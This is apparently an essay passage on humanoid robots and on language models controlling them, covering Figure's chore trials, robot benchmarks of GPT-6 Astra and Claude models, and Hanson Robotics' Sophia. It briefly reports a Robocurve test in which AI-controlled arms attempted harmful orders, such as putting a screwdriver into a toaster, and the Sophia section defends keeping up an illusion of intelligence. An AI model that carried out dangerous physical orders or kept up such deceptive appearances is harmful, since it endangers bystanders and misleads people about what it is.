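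The robots had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, fold four towels and put them into a basket, and make a bed. Figure set the rules beforehand, and Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) lists them. The robot had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, whose four corners had to meet to within about an inch. On the bed, both pillows and both top corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the mattress, and the cover had to be smooth. A partly finished chore earned no credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

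Figure used the homes' own sofas, beds and folding surfaces, but supplied toys, towels and bedding that did not appear in its fine-tuning data. An AI model checked for overlaps with that data, and people reviewed its findings. Staff scattered the toys and rumpled the beds without a fixed pattern.

Figure tested two versions of the software. One had gone through pretraining on Index. The other started from random weights, which means that it knew nothing at all before its training on the chore. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, copies the counts from Figure's chart:

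| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. This discrepancy is trivial, and the gap between the two versions is far too wide to be due to chance.

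The toys have the worst score partly because there are so many of them. If the robot's chances with each toy were independent, a robot that clears all 14 toys 40% of the time would handle each one correctly about 94% of the time, and the version without Index would do so about 81% of the time. A moderate improvement on each toy therefore becomes an eightfold improvement on the whole chore. Scoring the whole chore is fair, because an owner wants a tidy room, but it makes "six times better" sound like a bigger change in skill than it was.

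The same multiplication lowers the robot's odds when it has several chores to do. With a 56% success rate per chore, the chance of completing three independent chores in a row is 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56, or about 18%. For one chore of each kind, at the rates in the table, it is 17%. Real chores are not quite independent, since a robot that copes well with one home's lighting and floors will probably do better at everything there. Even so, an owner who left all three chores to the robot would usually find at least one failure. To complete all three nine times out of ten, the robot would need a success rate of about 97% on each.

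Speed is a smaller problem. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes Figure's footage, in which the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. In another scene, it failed to grip the last object, changed its angle and tried again. Epoch AI estimates that robots are three to ten times slower than people but thinks this matters little in a home, because the robot can work while the owner is out.

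### What the recordings added

Epoch AI also advises against assuming that a robot's skill will transfer to a new setting unless someone has shown that it does. By its own count, Figure has now shown transfer to new homes and new objects, but not to new chores. For each chore, Figure fine-tuned a separate version of the model on data collected elsewhere, then kept that version fixed across all 30 homes. Adcock's "without any new training" is therefore true only of the homes.

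Index itself also includes videos of people making beds. Figure says that none of the test chores accounts for more than 1.90% of the dataset. Infobae infers that the result doesn't depend on an excess of such videos, but at the upload rate Figure announced, 1.9% could amount to some 800 hours of bed-making for each day of recording, before filtering. The model was therefore probably trained on a great many examples of people doing the job, even though the house was new to the robot.

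None of this undermines the main comparison, which Figure ran carefully. It changed only the pretraining and kept the architecture, training settings, fine-tuning data and scoring the same for both versions. It also scored the attempts blind, which should mean that the scorers did not know which version they were watching. So recordings of people can make a robot much better at chores in unfamiliar homes. This is a substantial result because some roboticists doubted that it would work on a whole walking body.

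The comparison uses a weak baseline, a model with no pretraining. Most developers start from a model that has already learned from text and pictures, as Figure itself did with Helix 02. The gain of 48 percentage points therefore measures the advantage of human recordings over no pretraining, not how much they add to what a language model already provides. Figure offers one piece of evidence on how much they add: Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 model on the same chore with half as much fine-tuning data, even though Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. This is encouraging, but it is not a controlled test, because the two models differ in more than one way.

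Figure also tested whether more recordings would keep helping. It trained four models on increasingly large parts of Index, the largest part eight times the size of the smallest. Their error in predicting movements on held-back data fell steadily with each doubling. Figure used the models trained on less data to forecast the error of the one trained on the most, before training it, and the forecast was off by only 0.54% of the whole range. That is a good reason to expect the error to keep falling for a while. However, prediction error does not measure how often the robot will succeed at tasks such as making a bed, and an eightfold range is narrow compared with the hundredfold expansion that the company plans.

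The experiment is strong evidence that human data helps robots learn, but almost no evidence that a human shape does, because every robot in the test was a humanoid. Figure published no matching trial on a wheeled robot or one with grippers, either of which might have gained the same 48 points from Index.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* gives a different argument for the humanoid, which can squeeze between a bed and a wall where a wheeled base would have no room to turn. Like the usual case for legs, this argument is about where a robot can go, and it doesn't depend on whether robots can learn from video of people.

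### The blind gymnast

A humanoid can turn a somersault and yet fail to clear a floor of toys more often than not. Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, explains this by comparing the robot to a blind gymnast. To do a somersault, a robot needs to control its own body against a flat floor, but it doesn't have to see anything. Engineers know the weight and length of every part of that body, so they can simulate it accurately, let the software practise in simulation for what would be years of real time, and transfer the result to the real machine.

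Figure's System 0, for example, receives the state of the joints and the motion of the body, but no camera images. These inputs are enough for the robot to balance, turn and crouch.

A towel has no fixed shape, its friction depends on the cloth and the table, and the robot has to look at it to know where it is. This helps explain why simulation, as Goldberg noted, works poorly for handling objects. The simulation would need an accurate model of the towel and everything else in the house, as well as of the robot. Simulation has largely solved the part of the problem that somersaults involve, so a company can use them to make a spectacular video. Such videos mislead spectators about how close robots are to housework and investors about where the difficulty lies.

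Fan's point makes the data argument for a human shape mainly an argument for human-like hands. Human recordings are most valuable where simulation is worst, in the contact between hands and objects. They are less useful for the legs, because a robot can learn much of its leg control in simulation and a camera on a person's head seldom shows the wearer's legs.

### Touch, which video leaves out

Brooks, who built Cog, thinks contact is where learning from video will fail. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that people's skill with their hands depends on touch, which video doesn't record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a woman lit a match in a few seconds, then took about four times as long after experimenters numbed her fingertips. She fumbled with the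 match even though she could see it as well as before.

He anticipates the objection that learning from huge amounts of data has already worked for speech, pictures and text. He answers that in each of those fields, engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and prepare the signal well before large networks arrived. Speech recognition, for example, benefited from techniques that telephone engineers had developed to send a voice down a wire. Nobody has done comparable work on touch. He therefore thinks that a company collecting only video is collecting the wrong data, and that more of it will not help.

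The numbed fingers are strong evidence that people rely on touch. They are weaker evidence that robots need it, because the woman had learned to use her hands with feeling in them and had no time to adapt. A system that never had touch might make better use of sight.

Some recent results suggest that a human shape can let robots learn from people. The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed a set of household challenges for humanoids, chosen because they looked easy but were not, including getting through a self-closing door, turning clothes right side out, making a peanut butter sandwich, unlocking a lock with a key and washing a greasy pan. Holson describes in *Scientific American* (2026) how robots from the company Physical Intelligence put a key into a lock and did similar tasks without any force sensing. One would expect fitting a key to require touch, because the key hides the hole and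 a small error makes it jam.

So Brooks's argument is too strong if it means that no robot can do delicate work without touch. A camera close to the gripper can show a key tilting or stopping, and that may give the software enough information about the contact. But the result doesn't show that Figure's method will succeed at such work. Physical Intelligence's robots learned these tasks from recordings of robots, which include the actual commands to the motors. A film of a man unlocking his door includes neither the force he used nor a command that a robot could repeat. Success at a task is also weak evidence of speed or reliability, and people with normal feeling in their fingers are still far ahead on both.

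Figure's chores do not settle the question either, because a robot can handle towels, duvets and soft toys without a precise or gentle grip. For more delicate work, Figure has added touch. It credits some of Helix 02's new dexterity to touch sensors in the hands and cameras in the palms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human video alone will be enough.

### The same lessons in other bodies

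Holson set his challenges for humanoids, but Physical Intelligence met many of them using robots with arms and simple grippers and no legs. If such robots can also learn from videos of people, the data argument for humanoids is much weaker.

Robots without a human shape can learn from people, under certain conditions. Physical Intelligence trained vision-language-action models on both robot recordings and films of people, without building a human-shaped robot to match the films. In a model with no earlier training on robots, the internal representations of the two kinds of data formed separate groups. As the researchers pretrained the model on more varied robot data, the groups began to overlap. The models with more overlap also did better when the robots had to apply their skills in new situations. The most varied pretraining included data from other kinds of robot.

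This suggests that a model can learn which human movements correspond to which robot movements, even if the robot's body isn't built to match a person's. But the model first needs a large and varied supply of robot data, which the industry lacks. The best remaining form of the data argument is that a human shape, though not necessary, might reduce the amount of robot data needed.

Developers can also reduce the difference between person and robot by having people do chores with a handheld gripper like the robot's, fitted with a camera. The person loses some dexterity, but the recordings fit the robot from the start, so developers don't have to guess how to convert the movements of five fingers into those of a two-fingered gripper. Generalist's recordings from wearable devices can likewise be used with robots that aren't humanoid.

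Skild AI has gone furthest in building a model that doesn't depend on a particular body. It trains one model on many simulated robots with different numbers and lengths of limbs, so the model has to infer what kind of body it is controlling. Skild has shown it adapting to damaged legs and jammed wheels. Academic researchers have done something similar for navigation inside buildings, training a model on a million randomly varied simulated bodies. It then steered real robots of kinds that were not in its training. Both projects show that skills can transfer between bodies, but they mostly concern moving around and involve little learning from people. They don't yet show that a robot of any shape will learn to fold towels from videos.

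Brooks worries that a falling humanoid can injure people. He also expects designers to give up human features one after another as they find that other parts work better. He predicts that wheels will replace feet, that some machines will have one arm or three, and that many will have grippers or suction cups instead of hands. They will also have sensors that people lack, including eyes in their hands. He thinks these machines will do useful work and that companies will still call them humanoids.

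Some of this has already happened. Galbot's robot appears in lists of humanoids although it has wheels, and Figure's robot has cameras in its palms. The data argument gives designers little reason to keep legs, but a better one to keep two arms, a raised viewpoint and perhaps fingers, because recordings of people show those parts at work. Even that reason would weaken if Physical Intelligence's finding holds up and varied robot data become cheap to collect. At present such data are neither cheap nor plentiful. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure does not claim to have solved general humanoid robotics.

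## Language models in control of robots: GPT-6 Astra and its rivals

Figure taught Helix 2.5 to do chores by training it on recordings of people using their bodies. OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and promoted it mainly for work on a computer, but people soon connected it to robot arms that sliced cucumbers and painted the Golden Gate Bridge. If a model gained its abilities without a body and could then control a robot well, that would be strong evidence against the embodiment hypothesis.

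Physical Intelligence, which makes specialised robot models, cites Moravec's paradox as a reason to expect language models to fail at controlling robots. The paradox is that machines do well at things people find hard, such as chess and mathematics, and badly at things people find easy, such as picking up a chess piece. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, could not move its own pieces. If the pattern holds, a language model could keep improving at mathematics without getting better at washing dishes.

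For years engineers used language models only to plan a robot's actions. Understanding Robots, a publication on robotics, describes Google's SayCan system of 2022, in which a language model broke an order to clean up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, and other software moved the robot. The tests of 2026 were meant to show whether a general model could also control the robot's movements.

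### The same models in several bodies

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a report from Anthropic, tested twelve language models from Anthropic and four other companies. They used a robot arm on a fixed base, a four-legged robot with 12 joints called the Unitree Go2, and the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Nearly all the tests took place in simulation. The models controlled these bodies at four levels:

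| Level | What the language model produces | What does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The next force or movement, one step at a time | Nothing |
| Code | A program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | The program, running alone |
| Training | A scoring rule and a practice schedule for a small network | The trained network |
| Supervision | Orders such as "forward" or "turn", or corrections to proposed movements | A ready-made walking controller or VLA |

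The team tested direct control of the arm on LIBERO, a set of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. At each step the model received pictures of the scene and readings from force sensors in the gripper, then output seven numbers specifying how to move and turn the gripper and whether to close it. It never received object positions, so it had to find the plate in the picture and work out how far away it was.

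The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of its 200 attempts (5.5%), and many models completed none. Understanding Robots compares this with 86% for MolmoAct, a VLA. On these figures, training on robot data helped far more than general ability.

MolmoAct's 86% applies only to the benchmark's own tasks. Berman and colleagues made up three new tasks in scenes from the same benchmark, and MolmoAct could not do any of them. It had learned the benchmark's tasks rather than how to act in kitchens. When the language models supervised MolmoAct, and could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed, they all did worse on the familiar tasks than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview overrode it too often when it was right. On the new tasks, the strongest models improved on MolmoAct, and Mythos Preview solved a good share of them. With only 36 attempts per model, the size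 of that gain is uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because the VLA contributed practised movements and the language model detected when they didn't suit the task.

The team gave the language models a red cursor that they could move across the gripper camera's image to get the identity and distance of the object under it. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate under direct control rose from 6% to 32% on a subset of ten tasks. Depth maps of the whole image made almost no difference. The model could evidently plan the tasks, but it struggled to turn the camera image into a position to reach for.

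### Why legs were harder than an arm

The models did worse with legged robots. None got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Some newer models wrote programs that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, and on a good run a model could write code that walked it slowly through a maze. When Berman and colleagues gave the models a graphics processor and four hours to train their own network, the more advanced ones were reasonably good at getting the four-legged robot to its feet, but all of the models failed with the humanoid.

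A fixed arm can wait for its next command, while a standing humanoid starts to fall. As a rough approximation, treat the robot as a stiff pole balanced on one end, with its centre of mass h metres above the ground. A small lean θ₀ then grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t√(g/h))

where t is the time in seconds and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.8 metres per second squared. If h is 0.7 metres, a lean of one degree becomes about three degrees after half a second and about 21 degrees after a full second. Berman and colleagues put the rate needed for real-time control at about 83 commands a second. Language models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without spending time on reasoning, so the humanoid would be on the floor before the second command arrived.

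The team paused the simulation of the legged robots while the model worked out its answer, however, so slowness does not explain the failures in these tests. Even with unlimited time, the models could not coordinate 29 joints well enough to stand up. Faster computers would therefore solve only part of the problem. A standing robot also has to correct small errors immediately and in many joints together, whereas an arm that misses can usually try again.

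The models avoided most of this when they supervised a ready-made walking controller on the four-legged robot. They only had to set the speed and decide when to turn, and the newer ones could find their way through simple spaces. A compass reading, which gave the robot's direction in numbers, helped in every configuration the team tried.

In the team's tests on a real Go2, even this was unreliable. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mistook a table's reflection in a glass door for the table and ran the robot at the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 described a small bin as safely off to the left when it was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model could complete a loop of the office corridors by sight. Some missed the openings, and others turned too far and went back the way they had come.

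### Astra on real arms

Two months after Anthropic's report, OpenAI released Astra. Robocurve, a company that tests robots, had been asking models to put a block into a bowl. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%. Jay Chooi, one of Robocurve's founders, called the result a "huge jump".

These trials used physical robots, which matters because models with strong results in simulation can do much worse in the real world, according to Y Combinator's profile of Robocurve. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes the equipment Robocurve used in September, a pair of robot arms that list at $2,999 each. The language model received camera images and sent back arm positions.

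Robocurve designed that September test to see whether models would refuse dangerous orders, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, but it also recorded how well they carried the orders out. Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI, completed 6 of 71. The arms overheated in about 8% of all trials, but excluding those trials raises Astra's completion rate only from 62% to 64.5%. On another Robocurve test, StationeryBench, MolmoAct2 completed none of its 100 attempts.

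So the ranking from July had reversed, at least on this equipment. The general model did most of its tasks, and the specialised one, MolmoAct2, did hardly any. But MolmoAct2 is only one specialised model, and the tasks were probably unlike those it was trained on. A comparison with more competitors is less lopsided.

RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks built by a group of universities, briefly ranked Astra above all the specialised models, including Physical Intelligence's. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looks at the tasks behind that ranking. Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that needed precise movement. The opposite was true of the best specialised models. If the benchmark had included two or three more tasks that needed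 precise movement, another model might have come first.

An average over such different tasks is a poor measure of which model is better at controlling robots, so the separate results are more useful. Making the largest number from a set of tiles requires knowledge of what the digits mean, as well as the ability to push the tiles into order. Astra had that knowledge from its general training. A VLA with excellent control of the gripper can still fail because it can't work out which tile should go first.

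Specialised models are improving at this too. In August 2026, Generalist demonstrated that its model GEN-1.5 could learn a task from one human demonstration. When told to put a block into a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, the model removed the paper first without being asked. The next day, Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5, a general model, could also get the block into a covered bowl. Claude took seven minutes, compared with about seven seconds for GEN-1.5.

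### Why the harness mattered so much

Much of the delay came from the harness, the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a Robocurve trial in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Robocurve ran the trial with two sets of controls and the same limit on how often the harness could call the model:

| | Original controls | Modified controls |
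|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The modified controls let Astra set the arms' speed and send several movements at once. Robocurve developed them with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and left Astra unchanged.

The saving in time is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a task takes n movements, each lasting m seconds, and the model needs L seconds for a reply. If each reply contains k movements, the total time is

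T = (n/k) · L + n · m

For illustration, a task might require a robot arm to make 60 movements of one second each, with the model taking 15 seconds per reply. If each reply specifies one movement, the task takes 16 minutes, and the arm stands still for 15 of them. If each reply specifies ten movements, the task takes two and a half minutes.

Making fewer calls to the model can reduce cost more than time. If the harness resends all the earlier pictures with every call, late calls cost much more than early ones, and the total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. That may be why Robocurve's costs fell to a thirteenth while the time fell only to a quarter. The cost per success fell even further, from about $329 to $12.72, because half the original attempts had failed.

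Fewer calls may also explain the better success rate, because the model is less likely to reach the limit before finishing. With ten attempts on each side, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 5 successes against 10 about one time in thirty. The evidence that the harness saved time and money is stronger than the evidence that it made Astra more reliable.

When a model sends movements in batches, it gets no new information about its surroundings between replies. If a bottle rolls away after the second movement in a batch of ten, the other eight go to the wrong place. A bottle on a table usually stays where it is, so this problem is more likely to arise with something that is already moving, such as a person walking through the kitchen.

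The harness can matter as much in tasks that don't involve robots. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with a harness that lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. A robot score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and a model reported to be unable to do a task may soon succeed with a better harness.

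Harnesses also differ in how much they contribute. Robocurve's new controls included nothing specific to bottles, so Astra still had to work out where to grip and which way to turn. The cursor in Anthropic's tests supplied distances that the model could not judge well. A walking controller supplies an entire physical skill, so a language model that succeeds with one has shown that it can direct a robot that can already walk.

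### A simulated humanoid and nine models

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested how well they could control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1. In its benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim, the robot has three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. The language model writes code to move the robot, and a separate controller keeps it balanced. Each model gets five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, during which it can save instructions for itself. It then attempts the tasks in new scenes with a different layout and lighting.

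Laurente-Ticong gives the scores, which are out of 100 and include partial credit:

| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 33.1 |
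| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 29.1 |

Both model families quickly got better at controlling a robot. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 25 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than three months before the benchmark, and Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Fable 5.1.

The new Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If full marks meant success in all ten attempts, 40 of Astra's successes came from these four tasks, and it fully completed only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six.

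The models failed mostly at grasping objects. None of the nine got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. Several tried to put a box on a shelf, and every success came from pressing it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers around it. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis replaced an ordinary dish with a breakable one and told the models it was fragile. Seven of them, including Astra, broke it at least once.

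The broken dish is a good example of a model's knowledge failing to guide the robot's hand. Any of these models can explain how to carry a fragile plate, but the word "fragile" doesn't specify how much force to use. To carry the plate, the robot has to sense how hard it is pressing and ease off before the plate cracks.

These results fit Moravec's paradox only in part. Walking through a warehouse is easy for people, and the models did it perfectly when another program controlled the legs. Playing the toy piano takes little more than putting the right finger in the right place. Contact with loose, soft or breakable things remains hard, and it was also the weak point of simulation and of training on video of people.

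### An unfamiliar kitchen

Stanford University's Movement Lab connected GPT-6 Astra to a real Unitree robot and had it clean a kitchen it had never seen. According to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, the researchers reported that the robot cleaned up across the room and fetched an object it had seen earlier in response to a vague request. They had not collected training data from that kitchen or further trained the robot's movements.

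A vague request is a fair test of general ability because the robot has to work out which of many objects is meant, recall where it was, and go there. Figure's robots had also worked in unfamiliar homes, but Figure trained a separate version of its model for each chore, whereas the Stanford robot relied on Astra for knowledge of what cleaning a kitchen involves.

The claim that the robot was able to do these things doesn't show how often it succeeded. The phrase "additional" training also leaves open the possibility that the robot already had movement skills. The experiment is good evidence that a general model can direct a robot through a new room, but weaker evidence that the model can supply the movements.

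Wang Xingxing, the chief executive of Unitree, has proposed a harder standard. He thinks the technology will be mature when robots can complete 80% of the tasks they receive in 80% of unfamiliar environments, given only spoken or written orders. GPT-6.2 Astra was still well short of this, since its 61 successes in 100 attempts came in simulation, after practice and on a fixed list of ten tasks. In August 2026 Wang said a breakthrough might take a decade. After Astra came out, he shortened that to one or two years and suggested that OpenAI's next model, GPT-7, might bring it. Wang sells robots, so he has an interest in predicting an early date, though his earlier forecast went against that interest.

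### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argued in 2026 that intelligence does not require embodiment. They agree with defenders of the embodiment hypothesis that it requires grounding, but think grounding can come from sources other than a body.

One argument for their view starts with what a body provides. A child who pushes a cup sees it fall, and so learns what "push", "cup" and "fall" refer to and how they are related. This learning seems to require information about the world and, perhaps, the chance to act and see what happens. If a camera and the ability to run programs can provide these, arms and legs are one of several sources of grounding.

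The robot trials test this, because a model whose words had no connection with things should be unable to handle those things when asked. Astra put the block in the bowl 19 times out of 20, and it understood digits well enough to put tiles in order. Berman and colleagues found another sign of grounding when they replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, as though they could make little use of images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were getting information from the images that the descriptions left out. The ability to read a scene had improved from one version to the next, and no one has shown that the models had a body to learn with.

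The same trials suggest that grounding comes in degrees. Opus 4.6 recognised the bin but was wrong about where it was. Mythos Preview could name the objects in a kitchen but needed a cursor to judge how far to reach. These models connected words to kinds of object well but connected objects to places poorly. A defender of the embodiment hypothesis could reply that locating objects is exactly what one learns by having a body. That reply was stronger in July than in November, by which time Astra had partly overcome this weakness. OpenAI showed Astra making three-dimensional models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, and practice with such models on a computer might teach a good deal about space.

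Astra does have a body while it controls an arm, as a defender could also say, but this makes little difference because the model had already acquired most of its abilities. A defender could make a better case from the practice runs. In Anthropic's simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, old and new models mostly did about equally well on their first attempts, and the newer ones pulled ahead by learning from their failures. Artificial Analysis gave the models it tested five rehearsals before scoring them, so some of the ability they showed came from practice with a body, though only a simulated one.

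But the models were adjusting to their last few steps, not building up an understanding of the body over time. When Berman and colleagues deleted most of a model's record of its attempt at an arm task, keeping the first ten turns and the last six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. In another task, a model had to plan a whole walk from a map before setting out. The models improved with practice on an easy course, and Mythos Preview needed only one example. On a harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded after twenty practice runs. A few practice runs can correct a misjudged turn, but they are a poor substitute for the childhood learning described by the embodiment hypothesis.

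All of this depends on whether Astra's training included recordings of robots, which we cannot tell from the scores. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims the lead in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Robotics is not on that list, but Astra could still have been trained on robot recordings. OpenAI has robotics staff, including Thijs Simonian, who set up the painting of the bridge.

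Understanding Robots says it is almost certain that some of the tasks in the public demonstrations were missing from Astra's training data. If so, Astra could not have memorised solutions to those tasks, but it could still have learned how grippers move in general from recordings of quite different tasks. If it had thousands of hours of such recordings, its success would show that robot data works well in a very large model, but would be little evidence about minds without bodies. OpenAI could settle this by training two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one without, much as Figure did with recordings of people.

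Slow replies and weak grasping are weaker evidence against Ma and Narayanan's position than they seem. Slowness makes a robot useless for many jobs, but it doesn't show that the model lacks concepts. Engineers who drive a Mars rover understand rocks even though they wait many minutes to see the result of a command. Grasping failures are harder to interpret because they could come from the model, the simulated fingers, the camera or the code that connects them. Artificial Analysis could learn more by having a person do the laundry task with the same hands and view. If the person also failed, the equipment would be mainly at fault.

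So far, the robot trials support the embodiment hypothesis less than the view that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. The models' general ability carried over to machines they had apparently never controlled, and did so best in tasks that depended on knowing what things are and what people want done with them.

### What this means for the human shape

None of these results favours a humanoid. The G1 was the hardest body to control in Anthropic's tests. The comparison with the Go2 is fairly direct, since both robots had to stand up and keep their balance. The comparison with the arm is less direct because the arm had different tasks, but its fixed base let the models use what they knew without first having to keep the robot upright.

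A balance controller removes most of that handicap, as the perfect warehouse scores show. It also removes a reason to think that the language model benefits from having legs. The model sends the robot instructions on where to go and receives no information about how the legs got it there, so it could send much the same instructions to a robot on wheels.

Human-like hands did not obviously help either. The G1 succeeded with boxes by using its hands as two flat paddles, while Robocurve's arms stood bottles upright on a table. These results show that a general model can use its knowledge of human objects through a body that doesn't look human. They don't show that simpler hands are better, because the tasks were different and the G1's hands have only three fingers.

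If a general model can do a new task with little or no robot training, Figure's data argument for humanoids is also weaker, because developers need fewer recordings of people and so have less need for a robot body that matches theirs. The argument still applies to grasping, where general models are weakest.

Researchers disagree about how much of a robot's control general models will take over. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, thinks Astra will not take over everything, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. Estimates of Astra's size run to trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. π0, Physical Intelligence's first VLA, has 3.3 billion parameters and computes one second of movement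 in 73 milliseconds.

Shen's point about size also matters for the safety of humanoids. A fixed arm that loses its internet connection can stop, but a walking robot that stops controlling its legs falls over. Even if a model like Astra learns to fold towels and load dishwashers, a humanoid will need a smaller, faster system in its own body to keep it upright.

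## Sophia: a plan to teach AI human values through millions of humanoids

As chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that built the humanoid Sophia, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed putting expressive robots into homes and offices around the world. They would form bonds with people and learn what people care about by going through difficult moments with them. Astra and its rivals had learned what bowls are for, and which objects people want put away, before anyone connected them to a robot, but Goertzel had not expected AI to learn human values so easily. In a 2018 post on his website, he made two of the four claims for humanoids, describing mass-produced robots like Sophia as a way to bring general intelligence to the public and to help people and AI understand each other's values.

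### A face with three control systems

David Hanson, who designed Sophia, used to build sculptures for Disney's theme parks. *Sophia Robot* (Riccio, 2021), an article by the company's former creative director, describes him as an artist with no training in engineering or computer science. The robot was first switched on in February 2016 and appeared in public a month later. Its skin is made of Frubber, a soft polymer that Hanson's small team developed in a kitchen oven and that can form subtle expressions with little power. Sophia has more than 50 facial expressions, according to *Living with Super-Intelligent Robots*, Schmidt's interview with Goertzel. Cameras in its eyes and chest let it find and follow faces, and by 2019 the company's robots could recognise about 30 people.

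Three systems have controlled what Sophia says. A "timeline editor" plays a prewritten speech, a chatbot selects from a large stock of response templates according to the context, and OpenCog, an open-source system designed with AGI in mind, does some learning and reasoning. Goertzel wrote that most public appearances had used the first two. According to Riccio, the company at first scripted 90% of Sophia's events. He rehearsed one, a graduation speech, with the president of the art school where Sophia was to give it.

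In AI Podcast's *Sophia is not AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, a 2020 interview, Goertzel said he could not always tell which system was running after three or four minutes with the robot, but could after half an hour. A short stage appearance is therefore almost no evidence of what Sophia can understand.

In The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017), Goertzel said of Sophia, "None of this is what I would call AGI." In the 2020 interview he explained that Sophia's job even pulled the work away from AGI, because the robot had to chat about sport, the weather or whatever conference it was attending, and had no experience of any of them. To pursue AGI, he would have built a robot toddler that learned words for the things it saw, so that its language had some grounding. Speech recognition also could not handle Hong Kong accents, so the chatbot often received the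 wrong words and the robot sounded stupid.

### The show and the citizenship

Hanson was less careful, agreeing with the host of the *Tonight Show* that Sophia was "basically alive". Quartz's *How smart is the first robot citizen* reports that people had written Sophia's lines, and that experts who examined its published code thought it was best described as "a chatbot with a face". Goertzel compared the dialogue system to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, called Sophia "Wizard-of-Oz AI". Goertzel answered that he had never pretended the robot was close to human-level intelligence, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*.

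That answer is fair to Goertzel, but it doesn't excuse the company. He also told The Verge that the public's mistake was useful because it attracted attention and funding, and that it was less wrong to believe AGI had already arrived than to believe it never would.

Goertzel's better defence is that explaining a robot to people does little to change what they believe about it. Hanson's team let visitors in Austin talk to a robot modelled on the novelist Philip K. Dick while a man in another room controlled it. The visitors met the operator afterwards but still believed they had been talking to Dick. Goertzel concluded that people want the illusion, and that maintaining it is acceptable for a good purpose, such as comforting a patient with a fever. But if an explanation can't remove a false belief, designers have more reason not to create one, and the British Principles of Robotics object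 to deceptive robots in general.

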